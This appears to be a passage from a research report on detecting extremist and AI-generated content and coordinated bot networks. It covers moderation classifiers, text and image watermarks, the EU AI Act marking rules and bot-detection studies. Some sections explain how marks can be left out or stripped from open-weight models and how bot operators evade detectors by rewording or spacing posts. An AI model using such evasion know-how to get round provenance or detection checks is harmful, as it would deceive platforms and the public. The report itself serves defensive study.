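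Classifiers perform worse in languages with less written material online. Becker and colleagues cite tests in Southeast Asian languages in which detectors repeatedly failed on slang and implied hatred. Translating posts into English first does not reliably solve the problem, because the translation can be wrong. During Brazil's 2026 election, according to President Lula's campaign, Meta's automatic translation turned a comment calling his opponent a future prisoner into one calling him a future president.

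Models are also worse at recognising ideas than words. Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* that language models could interpret semi-coded insults for Muslims but were weaker on tropes, the recurring stories that present Muslims as a threat. A post can repeat such a story in polite language.

Images add another problem because the meaning may depend on the picture and words together. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) argues that most existing hateful meme datasets test only superficial understanding, so they do not show how well detectors perform. One meme in its own dataset is labelled hateful because of the accompanying post, so a detector given only the meme would have little basis for that label.

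*MM-HSD* (2025) uses a public set of 1,083 videos from the platform BitChute, about 43 hours in all, of which 431 are classed as hateful. In some the hatred is spoken, while in others it appears only as on-screen text, which software that analyses just the pictures may miss. The "Slop Jihad" clips on TikTok would be harder still to classify, because a viewer has to know that the man in the football crowd is a bomber, and the clip may not identify him.

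These collections also contain a far higher share of hateful material than a real platform does. About 40 per cent of the BitChute videos and 46 per cent of the HateBench texts are hateful. A detector's precision on such a test is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a billion ordinary posts.

Sorting pictures for researchers is easier, because a mistake wastes only some of their time. In *More is More*, Baele, Brace and Naserian (2025) applied computer vision to thousands of images from incel platforms. One method grouped similar pictures without labels, and another detected particular kinds of object. They recommend using such tools alongside human analysis.

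### The Dutch case for human moderators

The most detailed argument for keeping people involved comes from ICCT's research for the Dutch government. The summary report, *Blurred Boundaries* (van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), examines whether anyone could build a reliable framework for recognising terrorist, illegal and implicit extremist content (ICCT's term for borderline content) without restricting free expression.

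They collected every post that nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit had published around two events. One was the violence surrounding a football match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The other was the projection of a white supremacist slogan onto a bridge in Rotterdam at New Year, including the later court case. The team then coded the posts by hand, looking for five kinds of sign:

- hidden meaning, such as irony or coded words;
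- links to extremist groups, ideas or symbols;
- distorted references to history or current events;
- subtle prompts to act;
- a presumed intention to cause harm.

The coders required a combination of signs and also had to ask whether a post was satire, art or a legitimate contribution to public debate.

Van Ginkel and colleagues concluded that a universal, reliable framework is not feasible at present. The signs depended heavily on who was speaking and to whom, and extremists change their codes faster than anyone can update a list of them. The human coders also disagreed with one another, and their backgrounds could influence their judgments.

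Two months later, ICCT concluded more firmly in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) that automated systems handle open terrorist propaganda adequately but cannot reliably interpret irony or cultural references, so human moderators are indispensable. One of its examples is an AI-generated Dutch song against asylum centres that stayed on Spotify because it did not clearly break the rules, although it contains racist caricatures and alludes to a conspiracy theory about population replacement. ICCT objected to large cuts in moderation staff, including about 800 jobs at TikTok's owner in Malaysia and the Netherlands.

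This conclusion is worded more strongly than the evidence justifies. The Dutch study found that people judged implicit content inconsistently. It describes no test of software on the same posts, so it cannot show that people did better. ICCT also cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies' AI projects fail, but that figure covers business uses in general and does not measure performance in moderation.

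### What language models change

Language models weaken the claim that software cannot recognise implied meaning, since a model that can explain nine in ten incel terms can interpret more of that forum's language than most human moderators could. They also do well on more ordinary moderation. In Becker and colleagues' study, a language model that judged the HateBench texts had 92 per cent recall and 82 per cent precision on hateful text. Its F1 of 0.865 was about as good as that of the best dedicated detector.

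Despite that precision, the model wrongly classified 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts as hateful, or 18 per cent. The rate would be much lower on a real platform, where most posts do not discuss religion, race or sexuality. But the errors would most affect people who do discuss these subjects, often because they belong to the groups concerned.

Internal tests at one platform found a smaller gap between models and people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a language model that labels samples of pictures and videos so that the company can estimate how much content breaks its rules. The model's accuracy was within about 3 per cent of human reviewers', and its F1 score was within about 0.5 per cent. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, because the verdicts of three people voting together differed measurably from those of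 one person.

Meta has gone furthest in acting on such results. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. The company aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people and find 10 per cent more violations.

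Those averages do not settle the Dutch argument, because Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives detailed results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but none for extremism. Meta says the new systems can interpret code words and the slang of small subcultures, and that they cover the languages of 98 per cent of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. A system can cover a language without understanding its jokes, however, and *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional.

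*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), an outside test of moderation models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, also found weaknesses and recommended human oversight. It used synthetic text and data from ten earlier human-labelled collections.

A common compromise is to divide the work by difficulty. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a scheme in which models decide easy cases alone and people decide hard ones, with the model's reasons and the relevant rule in front of them. The weak point is the sorting, because a model that misses a coded joke will also classify the case as easy, and no person will see it. A platform can limit these misses by also sending people a random sample of the easy cases.

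ICCT also recommends combining AI screening with human review, so the disagreement is mostly about how many people platforms need and for what. There is a good reason to keep human reviewers even if they are no more accurate than AI. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only draw on the past, while communities need to discuss and revise their rules. Meta trained its models partly on people's past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). If hardly anyone makes such decisions in future, the next models will have few human rulings on new symbols and new kinds of satire to learn from.

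### Who pays for the errors

Wrongful removal can destroy evidence. In 2017 YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find extremist videos, and it took down thousands of clips documenting the war in Syria. Activists had posted many of them to record atrocities. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage, worked to have videos restored. A propaganda film and a witness's recording can contain nearly identical images, so a classifier that relies on images will treat them alike. An uploader who has been killed or has fled cannot appeal, and may have had the only other copy.

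These mistakes affect Arabic speakers disproportionately, as Rogers noted when describing the removal of harmless Arabic posts. Developers can introduce this bias unintentionally through their training data. If most of the Arabic examples they collect are jihadist propaganda, the classifier may learn to treat ordinary religious phrases as a warning sign. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless English posts and 0.5 per cent of harmless Arabic ones, a person who wrote 1,000 harmless posts a year would expect one false flag in English and five in Arabic. On a platform that counts repeated violations, five could be enough for the Arabic speaker to lose their account.

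Similar errors affect other groups. With Becker and colleagues' settings, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people, but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one from a speaker who was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared with the original study's settings, so a platform's choice of threshold can cause or prevent such errors, which overall scores can easily hide.

Companies' own figures make the total hard to judge. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in a quarter of 2025 Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram. For 200 billion items, 0.1 per cent would be 200 million. The share of removals that were wrong would be a more useful figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that it removed less than 1 per cent of all items. If both figures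 were at their upper limits, one removal in ten would be a mistake, but the true share can't be calculated from the limits alone. Neither figure is specific to extremism.

Appeals can repair some of the damage if a competent person reads them. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. But *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake could often appeal only through more AI.

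*IYKYK* warns that repeated exposure to violent or hateful material can cause human reviewers psychological harm, including trauma from other people's suffering. Its annotators were doctoral researchers who earned $37 an hour and had plans to protect their mental health. Commercial moderators often have much less protection. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced moderation to low-paid workers in Kenya, whose employer became notorious for mistreating them.

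Better software reduces the number of moderators needed, but it can make the work worse for those who remain. In the billion-post example, each of the 1,050 moderators who check the classifier's flags sees about nine extremist posts in a shift, among some 950 harmless ones. After the second check, each of the remaining 20 sees more than 400 extremist posts in a shift. A platform that adopts the second check should therefore give those 20 people shorter shifts and blur images by default, even though both measures slow the review.

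## Does it help to detect that something was made by AI?

Knowing that AI made an item helps in a minority of cases, mainly when the item deceives people about an event or a speaker, or when investigators want to find the tool that made it. Software that judges from the content alone makes too many mistakes to establish whether AI made an item. Marks that the generator adds are better evidence, but people who run downloaded models can leave them out.

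### Extremist and synthetic are different things

Detecting that something was made by AI does not show whether it is extremist. A platform that removed items for being synthetic would delete a harmless AI-made birthday card and leave up a genuine execution video. Hate rules therefore tend to apply regardless of how a post was made, and TikTok and Meta both explicitly apply theirs to AI-made content.

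*AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), a report by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, shows that a post's AI origin seldom matters to moderation. It covers 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026, which drew more than 30 million views. About a third depicted Jews as greedy, and about a fifth concerned the Holocaust, often mocking it. The formats included fake trailers for children's animated films (PPC Land, 2026). Viewers don't mistake these trailers for real footage, and a moderator can judge them without knowing whether AI made them.

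Another fifth of the posts contained violent rhetoric about real events, and some of these described events that never happened. Here the origin does matter, because a realistic clip of a murder would be evidence of a crime if it were genuine. Fake footage of a massacre can lead people to seek revenge the same evening. Wrongly labeling real footage as synthetic is just as serious, because the killers can use the detector's result to deny the crime.

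Detection can also help against impersonation. The deepfakes that promoted Muhammad Qasim as the Mahdi worked only if viewers believed that the imams and politicians in them had endorsed him.

Investigators may also want to trace the tool, so that its developer can close the accounts responsible and repair the safeguard that failed. CyberWell wants platforms to use embedded watermarks to follow content from one account to another. But a watermark may identify only the tool. Two accounts that post clips from a generator with millions of users may have no other connection, and only the developer's records could show who made the clips.

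Tracing copies of an item doesn't require detecting whether AI made it. CyberWell found an AI-made audio clip about a 9/11 conspiracy theory in nearly 60,000 TikTok videos. Audio matching could find most of those videos whether a person or a machine had made the clip.

### Judging from the content alone

A statistical detector is a classifier trained on human-made and AI-made items. In text, it can learn from word choice, sentence patterns and how predictable each word is. In pictures, it looks for faint regularities that generators leave in the pixels. Video detectors can also compare successive frames and check whether a speaker's lips match the sound.

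All of these detectors learn from the output of generators that existed when their developers gathered the examples. A new generator may leave different or fewer traces. Platforms also compress most uploads, which discards fine detail and can remove the traces.

The results for text have been poor. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Detection was better in the study that Futurism reported on, with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on social media posts by open-weight models, but that is still too low for routine use. Suppose 2 per cent of posts are AI-written, the share that Wells cites for AI-generated content on British far-right accounts. Out of 1,000 posts, a detector that correctly classifies 80 per cent of each kind would flag 16 of the 20 AI-written posts and 196 of the 980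 that people wrote, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

For pictures and video, the main difficulty is knowing how far to trust a detector's published score. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the European Union's code on marking AI content treats forensic detection as not yet reliable enough, and that no common benchmarks exist. A vendor's claim of 99 per cent accuracy therefore means little unless the buyer knows whether the test included unfamiliar generators and compressed files, and how many genuine items the detector wrongly flagged.

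A detector can still help a person examine one important item. An investigator with a suspicious massacre video can treat a high score as a reason to look for earlier copies, identify the place and contact witnesses. The investigator should not rely on the score alone, because an error could start a riot or discredit a survivor.

### A watermark in the words

Detecting a watermark avoids guesswork because the generator leaves the signal on purpose. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an explainer from the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the simplest version for text. At each step, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two groups, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can sort the words again and count how many came from the favoured group.

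If each group holds half of the suitable words, text without a watermark will take about half its words from the favoured group by chance. A watermarked text might take 65 per cent, a figure invented for illustration.

| Length in words | Favoured words expected in unmarked text | Favoured words in marked text | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many as marked text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
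| 20 | 10 | 13 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 1 in 75,000 |

A watermark's preference for certain words can be strong evidence in a 200-word leaflet but worthless in a 20-word slogan. ArentFox Schiff compares the method to a coin weighted 51 to 49 and says the bias becomes visible after hundreds of tosses. But detecting a bias that small with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 tosses, so a usable watermark needs a stronger preference or a cleverer design.

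Editing weakens the signal. If somebody replaced half of the 200 words, the text would contain about 115 favoured words, and about one in 50 unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many. In many designs, the key determines which words are favoured based on the words just before them, so each replacement also spoils the check on the words that follow.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a different design, a version of the SynthID-Text method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. With the watermark, the key and the few preceding words settle it instead. Neither word becomes more common overall, so a reader has no favoured group of words to notice. Someone with the key can check how well the text fits the choices the key would have produced.

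This method doesn't work where only one word is right, as in the answer to a sum or the title of a famous book. The text must also be long enough. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the drafters of the European code discussed a threshold with major AI companies and set it at 200 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in shorter texts. Exempting very short text is sensible, but the exemption covers most slogans, captions and hostile replies.

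In research on extremist material, a text watermark could be most useful for identifying machine translations. A translation by Claude carries the mark because the model chose every word, even if a preacher wrote the original. Researchers could use the mark to count some of the machine-translated leaflets they now miss, and an occasional error would matter much less in a count than in a decision to remove a post. Translating the text again with another tool would usually destroy the mark.

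Few people can check for a watermark, however. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered its text detector only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the European Union as examples, but not social media platforms. The detector finds only Claude's watermark. Other companies use their own keys, so someone with an anonymous leaflet would have to ask each company to check it.

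### Marks in pictures and signed records

An image generator can put a watermark in the picture itself by changing many pixels in a pattern too faint to see. A detector looks for the pattern across the whole picture, so damage to one part may not erase it. The pattern carries little information beyond which generator made the picture.

A signed record contains much more. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are also called Content Credentials. When a camera, editing program or AI tool creates a file, it records what it did, adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key that only the tool's maker holds. Anyone can then check the signature with the maker's public key and confirm that the file still matches the fingerprint. If somebody alters the file without signing a new record, the check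 fails.

The record is stored as metadata, which is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. People do these things routinely when they share pictures, so the record can disappear without an extremist trying to remove it. OpenAI now also adds a SynthID watermark, because a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Its public tool checks pictures for both. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since the picture may have lost them.

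A mark can also mislead people when it is present. Anthropic attaches a signed record to picture files that Claude has made or processed, so the record alone does not show that Claude invented the scene. A witness who used an AI tool to convert a genuine photograph could get a file with an AI mark. Signed records also raise a privacy problem for such witnesses. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, objected that the European code's second draft gave too little guidance on personal data in signed metadata.

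### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires AI-generated content to be marked. An amendment that took effect a few days before that date gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin. That grace period has now ended. The amendment also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but not the other transparency duties.

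The article treats companies that provide AI systems differently from the people and organisations that use them. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, whatever the content shows. The rule covers a cartoon of a bomber as well as a fake news report. Providers can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

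Users, whom the Act calls deployers, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission defines a deepfake as something that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Garina reports that the Commission's draft guidelines excluded clearly fictional scenes, such as talking animals, so the carrot caliph would probably need no label. The rule for satire is looser. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Extremists who want people to believe a fake massacre is real will not label it.

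Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose final version appeared in June 2026. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberWell found that Grok's image tool had been used for some antisemitic posts. Grok's developer was not on the list, but the legal duty still applies to it.

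The code recommends combining several kinds of mark, because no single kind is at once effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that signatories must preserve existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when a file passes through their own AI systems, and that their terms must forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata.

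These promises bind the companies that make AI tools more than the platforms where people see the results. Garina notes that the draft guidelines generally did not treat a platform that only hosts other people's content as a deployer. The code encourages platforms to preserve labels, and the European Union's separate law on digital services places obligations on the largest platforms. A picture can therefore lose its valid record after it leaves the generator and before people see it.

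### Why open tools may leave no mark

A company that runs its own model can add a watermark to all the text and images it generates. But someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the generation software themselves, so they can use a version that doesn't add the watermark.

Developers could instead train the mark into the model's parameters. The first draft of the European code suggested this, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, and WITNESS later asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models than the second draft contained. Such a mark would be harder to leave out, but users could still remove it by altering the parameters, as they can with a trained refusal.

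This makes marks least useful against the people who most want to deceive. A teenager who puts a bomber into a football video with a popular template tool will probably produce a marked file, but the mark adds nothing because viewers can already see that the scene is invented. An organised group that fabricates an atrocity has good reason to use a tool that leaves no mark. Marks may still catch careless groups and people who, in a hurry after an attack, use whatever app is on their phone.

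### What a label changes

Labels can work only if people see them, and they may affect attention more than belief. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge has pointed to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know it is AI-generated. That evidence concerns media in general. People may like or share a post less because they find AI pictures dull, without rejecting what the picture implies about Muslims or Jews.

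Even so, lower engagement could reduce exposure on a recommendation feed. Suppose a video has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three audience trials, and a label cuts that to 24 per cent. The chance of passing all three falls from 2.7 per cent to 1.4 per cent, roughly halving the number of such videos that reach a mass audience. This works only if the platform adds the label before the first trial, and supporters who enjoy AI cartoons may not lose interest.

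Labels are less likely to change what a committed audience believes. The far-right pictures of strong Irishmen were obviously fake but still served their purpose. CyberWell found that the AI-made antisemitic posts that stayed online often carried disclaimers, such as tags calling them satire or educational. An "AI-generated" label could likewise suggest that a post shouldn't be taken seriously.

Warnings are more useful when a post makes a factual claim. If a clip appears to show migrants burning a church, viewers can learn from an AI label that the clip is not evidence, but not whether the church burned, since people also use AI to illustrate real events. A correction saying that the church is undamaged would settle that, and would work equally well against a genuine old video with a false caption.

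Labels could also make unmarked fakes more convincing, because some viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. This mistake would help fakes from downloaded models most. OpenAI's checking tool avoids it by giving no conclusion when it finds no mark, but feeds show unlabelled pictures without that caution.

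## Can automated and coordinated accounts be detected?

Software can find many automated accounts and many groups of accounts that secretly work together, but language models have made both harder to spot. The software examines who posts, when, and alongside whom, so it doesn't depend on interpreting coded jokes or recognising synthetic pictures. However, every method also flags some real people.

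### Judging one account

The older approach judges each account separately, with a classifier trained on accounts that researchers have labelled as bots or people. Typical features are how often and how regularly an account posts, how old it is, how many followers it has, whether its profile is filled in, and how its posts are worded. Botometer, a widely used tool for Twitter, combines more than 1,000 features into a score from 0 to 5.

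Some account features are much easier to fake than others. An operator can use a language model to rewrite every post but cannot change the platform's record of when an account opened. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One that used only profile details and account history had an AUC of 0.977, while one that used only text had an AUC of 0.830. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to look more human, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account-history classifier's AUC hardly changed.

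The alterations were simple and did not involve a language model. The data are also several years old, and nearly half the people in them had a verified badge, compared with about 1 per cent of the bots. The software may therefore partly have learned to recognise public figures. Katyal also notes that operators can buy old accounts, which makes an account's age weaker evidence.

### Finding accounts that act alike

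Some accounts look normal until someone compares them with others. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for comparing them. The method connects two accounts when they share the same item, such as a post, a web link or an image, and strengthens the connection each time they do it again. It then drops the weak connections and looks for dense clusters among the rest. Many versions count a shared item only if the two accounts shared it within a short time of each other, called the window.

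For example, suppose five accounts repost some of the same three posts. The table shows how long after each post appeared they did so.

| Account | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| B | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 25 seconds |
| C | 40 seconds | 45 seconds | 35 seconds |
| D | 31 minutes | Did not repost | 95 minutes |
| E | Did not repost | 50 seconds | 3 hours |

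With a one-minute window, A, B and C match one another on all three posts. E matches each of them once, on post 2, and D matches nobody. If the software keeps only pairs with at least two matches, A, B and C form a cluster without D and E. With a one-day window, D and E each match A, B and C twice, so the same rule puts all five in one cluster, even though D and E may be people who like the same things.

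In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 verified information operations, which are covert campaigns to influence opinion. The shortest windows regularly produced clusters made up almost entirely of campaign accounts in some operations, such as one labelled Egypt and UAE, but short windows hardly ever did so in others, such as Armenia's. Longer windows detected slower campaigns but included more ordinary users. An investigator who doesn't know how a campaign behaves therefore has to try several windows.

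Researchers have adapted the method to video. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) links accounts that point to the same websites, or that repeatedly reply to the same users or combine their own videos with those users' videos.

### The fox8 botnet

A network of bots that apparently used ChatGPT provided an early test of both approaches. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it through its operator's carelessness, by searching Twitter for a stock phrase from ChatGPT's refusals that bots sometimes posted by mistake. About three-quarters of the accounts they sampled probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts that they named fox8 after one of the sites. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was neither extremist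 nor state-run.

Individually, the accounts looked like those of real people. Most were more than seven years old, many posted stolen selfies, and they mixed their own tweets with replies and retweets. Botometer recognised almost none of them as bots. As a group they stood out because each followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, whereas the number of followers that real people have varies widely. The three websites also linked the accounts, since they were registered within two days of each other and ran from the same internet address.

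Yang and Menczer also tried OpenAI's since-withdrawn detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. It achieved an F1 of 0.84 on the 1,140 bots and 1,140 people, but it also flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. When the researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors, and "amen" scored above the threshold.

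### Why high scores mislead

Bot detectors often score close to 100 per cent on published datasets. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, showed that very simple rules based on a few features did almost as well on most of these datasets. The datasets were easy because researchers had collected the bot accounts and the human accounts differently. Detectors that learned the peculiarities of their training data did badly on other datasets, even when the training data combined several collections.

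Datasets of bots that use language models may have the same weakness. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported 98.46 per cent accuracy on the fox8 accounts and their human comparison group, and 97.50 per cent on a set of simulated bots. Several older detectors scored around 50 per cent on one or both datasets, some because they flagged nearly every account. But a version of TRACE-Bot that used only profile data was as accurate as the full system on the fox8 data and more accurate on the simulated bots. The human accounts in the fox8 data came from four older datasets, so a profile may reveal which dataset an account came from as much as whether a person runs it.

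Bots, like extremist posts, are a small minority on a real platform, so most of the accounts that detection software flags could still belong to people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots. At the error rates in the fox8 test, the software would catch 987 of them and wrongly flag about 1,740 people.

Detectors identify bot accounts much more accurately from many posts than from one. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages, and trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. On single messages, the best AUC was 0.97 on their own data but only 0.72 on fox8, a separate set of bot accounts. When they averaged the scores of each account's messages, the best AUC on fox8 rose to 0.989, and 20 messages per account were enough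 for about 0.97. Averaging helps because the errors on individual messages partly cancel out. They warn that the fox8 bots had exposed themselves and were relatively easy to spot, and that today's bots may be much harder to detect. They oppose using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

Bots that adapt are a harder test for detectors. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026), 80 bots spent five days on a purpose-built social network with people recruited for the study. The bots were not run by language models, but they had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting caught. Two detectors trained on older Twitter datasets had a precision of between 0.40 and 0.56. One version reached 0.51 by flagging every account, so the others did little better than guessing.

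Participants also reported accounts they suspected. Pooling their reports, giving more weight to more accurate reporters, gave a precision of 0.67 but found only about half the bots, because nobody reported three-quarters of the accounts. Retraining the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment improved them considerably, but a platform facing a new campaign has no such labels at first.

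### When every message is different

Looking for copied text no longer works now that bots can reword every message, and looking at the timing of posts can fail too. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted invented campaigns among 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. In each campaign, 5 to 20 synthetic channels mixed posts pushing a fictional story with ordinary-looking ones, all written by a language model.

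Searching for identical text found copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance once each channel reworded the story. Timing gave an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted almost together, but about 0.5 when they did not. Comparing links helped only if the posts contained them. Comparing posts by meaning did much better and found every campaign whose channels pushed the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian. But when each channel pushed a vaguer story only once a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Operators who post less lose some of the volume that makes automation attractive, so even an imperfect detector limits what they can do.

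Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for every channel. All the methods failed because the ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do. Ordinary accounts on real platforms could also become more alike if more people let AI write their posts.

AI developers and platforms hold most of the remaining evidence. Developers can monitor their customers' requests, and platforms can see which accounts log in from the same devices or addresses. The invented personas that OpenAI reported in June 2026 spread political propaganda, and the AI-assisted network in Rwanda supported the government, but neither was extremist. Extremist cases may be rarer or smaller, or companies may not publish them.

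If swarms of AI agents appear, they might still coordinate in ways that detectors could look for. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that such agents reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns, even without direct human control. Nobody has shown that detectors would recognise this coordination on a large platform.

### Volunteers who look like bots

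*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) points out that methods for detecting coordination assume genuine users act independently. Members of a movement often act together. A detector would have been right to link the Islamic State supporters behind the hashtag campaigns of 2014, but they were people, not bots. It would also group worshippers who share the same fundraising link within minutes of an attack on their mosque.

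Coordinated accounts are not necessarily automated or extremist. Distinguishing authentic from deceptive coordination is "still largely unsolved", according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025). A platform that finds a cluster of coordinated accounts still has to check what they post and whether they hide a common operator.

Detectors also wrongly flag some groups more than others. In the Telegram test, a detector set to catch 80 per cent of the channels in one quiet campaign also flagged about 17 per cent of the genuine ones. It flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were very small, and another method flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Channels that relay the same sources as their neighbours,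 as many activist communities do, were most at risk. In the simulated Telegram, some genuine channels that had merely picked up a campaign's story were also flagged.

Detectors that use language models can make similar mistakes. *MAG-Bot* (2026), a system in which several AI agents assess an account from different angles, caught more bots with little posting history but wrongly flagged more institutions and other closely managed human accounts. Some detectors keep up with new bots by learning from their own decisions. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that these detectors could reinforce their own errors and suppress legitimate minority voices.

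### What researchers lost

Outsiders need a lot of data to find a coordinated group, because the evidence is in who else shared the same items and when. From about 2010, many platforms supplied such records through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a researcher's software request data in bulk. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes how Facebook sharply restricted its API after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, and how Twitter and then Reddit later ended free access.

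*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) also reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had widely used to study its platforms. One group that joined a data-sharing scheme with Meta waited almost two years for the data. Researchers can instead collect public pages automatically, but some fear losing whatever official access they still have if they publish the results.

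Official access may also leave out the most important data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve, and found that engagement figures were missing or out of date and moderation labels were absent. Because of these gaps, researchers struggle to study coordination and are likely to underestimate harm.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that researchers keep testing bot detection tools on old Twitter accounts and cannot easily check them on current ones. Yang and Menczer finished collecting the fox8 data in spring 2023 and warned that it might become impossible to repeat the study. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could gather more than a million Telegram messages because the platform's public channels remain open to researchers. However, Telegram doesn't publish data on what it removes, so they had to make up test campaigns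 to know which channels were taking part.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask users to prove that they are human instead of looking for bots. In *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed a way to do this without revealing who the user is. An institution such as a government checks that someone is a real person and issues a digital credential, which the person keeps on a phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the user holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else.

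If each person could get only one credential, and a platform allowed only one account per credential, the operator of a network the size of fox8 would need credentials from 1,140 people. This limit would make large botnets expensive, but it would do little to stop extremist volunteers, who are real people and could post AI-written material from verified accounts.

The scheme would also have disadvantages for people who depend on anonymity. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes a trade-off between protection from manipulation and privacy, anonymity and personal autonomy. Even when the cryptography hides a name from the website, the issuer decides who gets a credential. A government could refuse one to a dissident, and a refugee without papers might be unable to obtain one. Other systems tie the account to a passport or identity card, and a leak could expose an informant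 inside a neo-Nazi group as well as its members.

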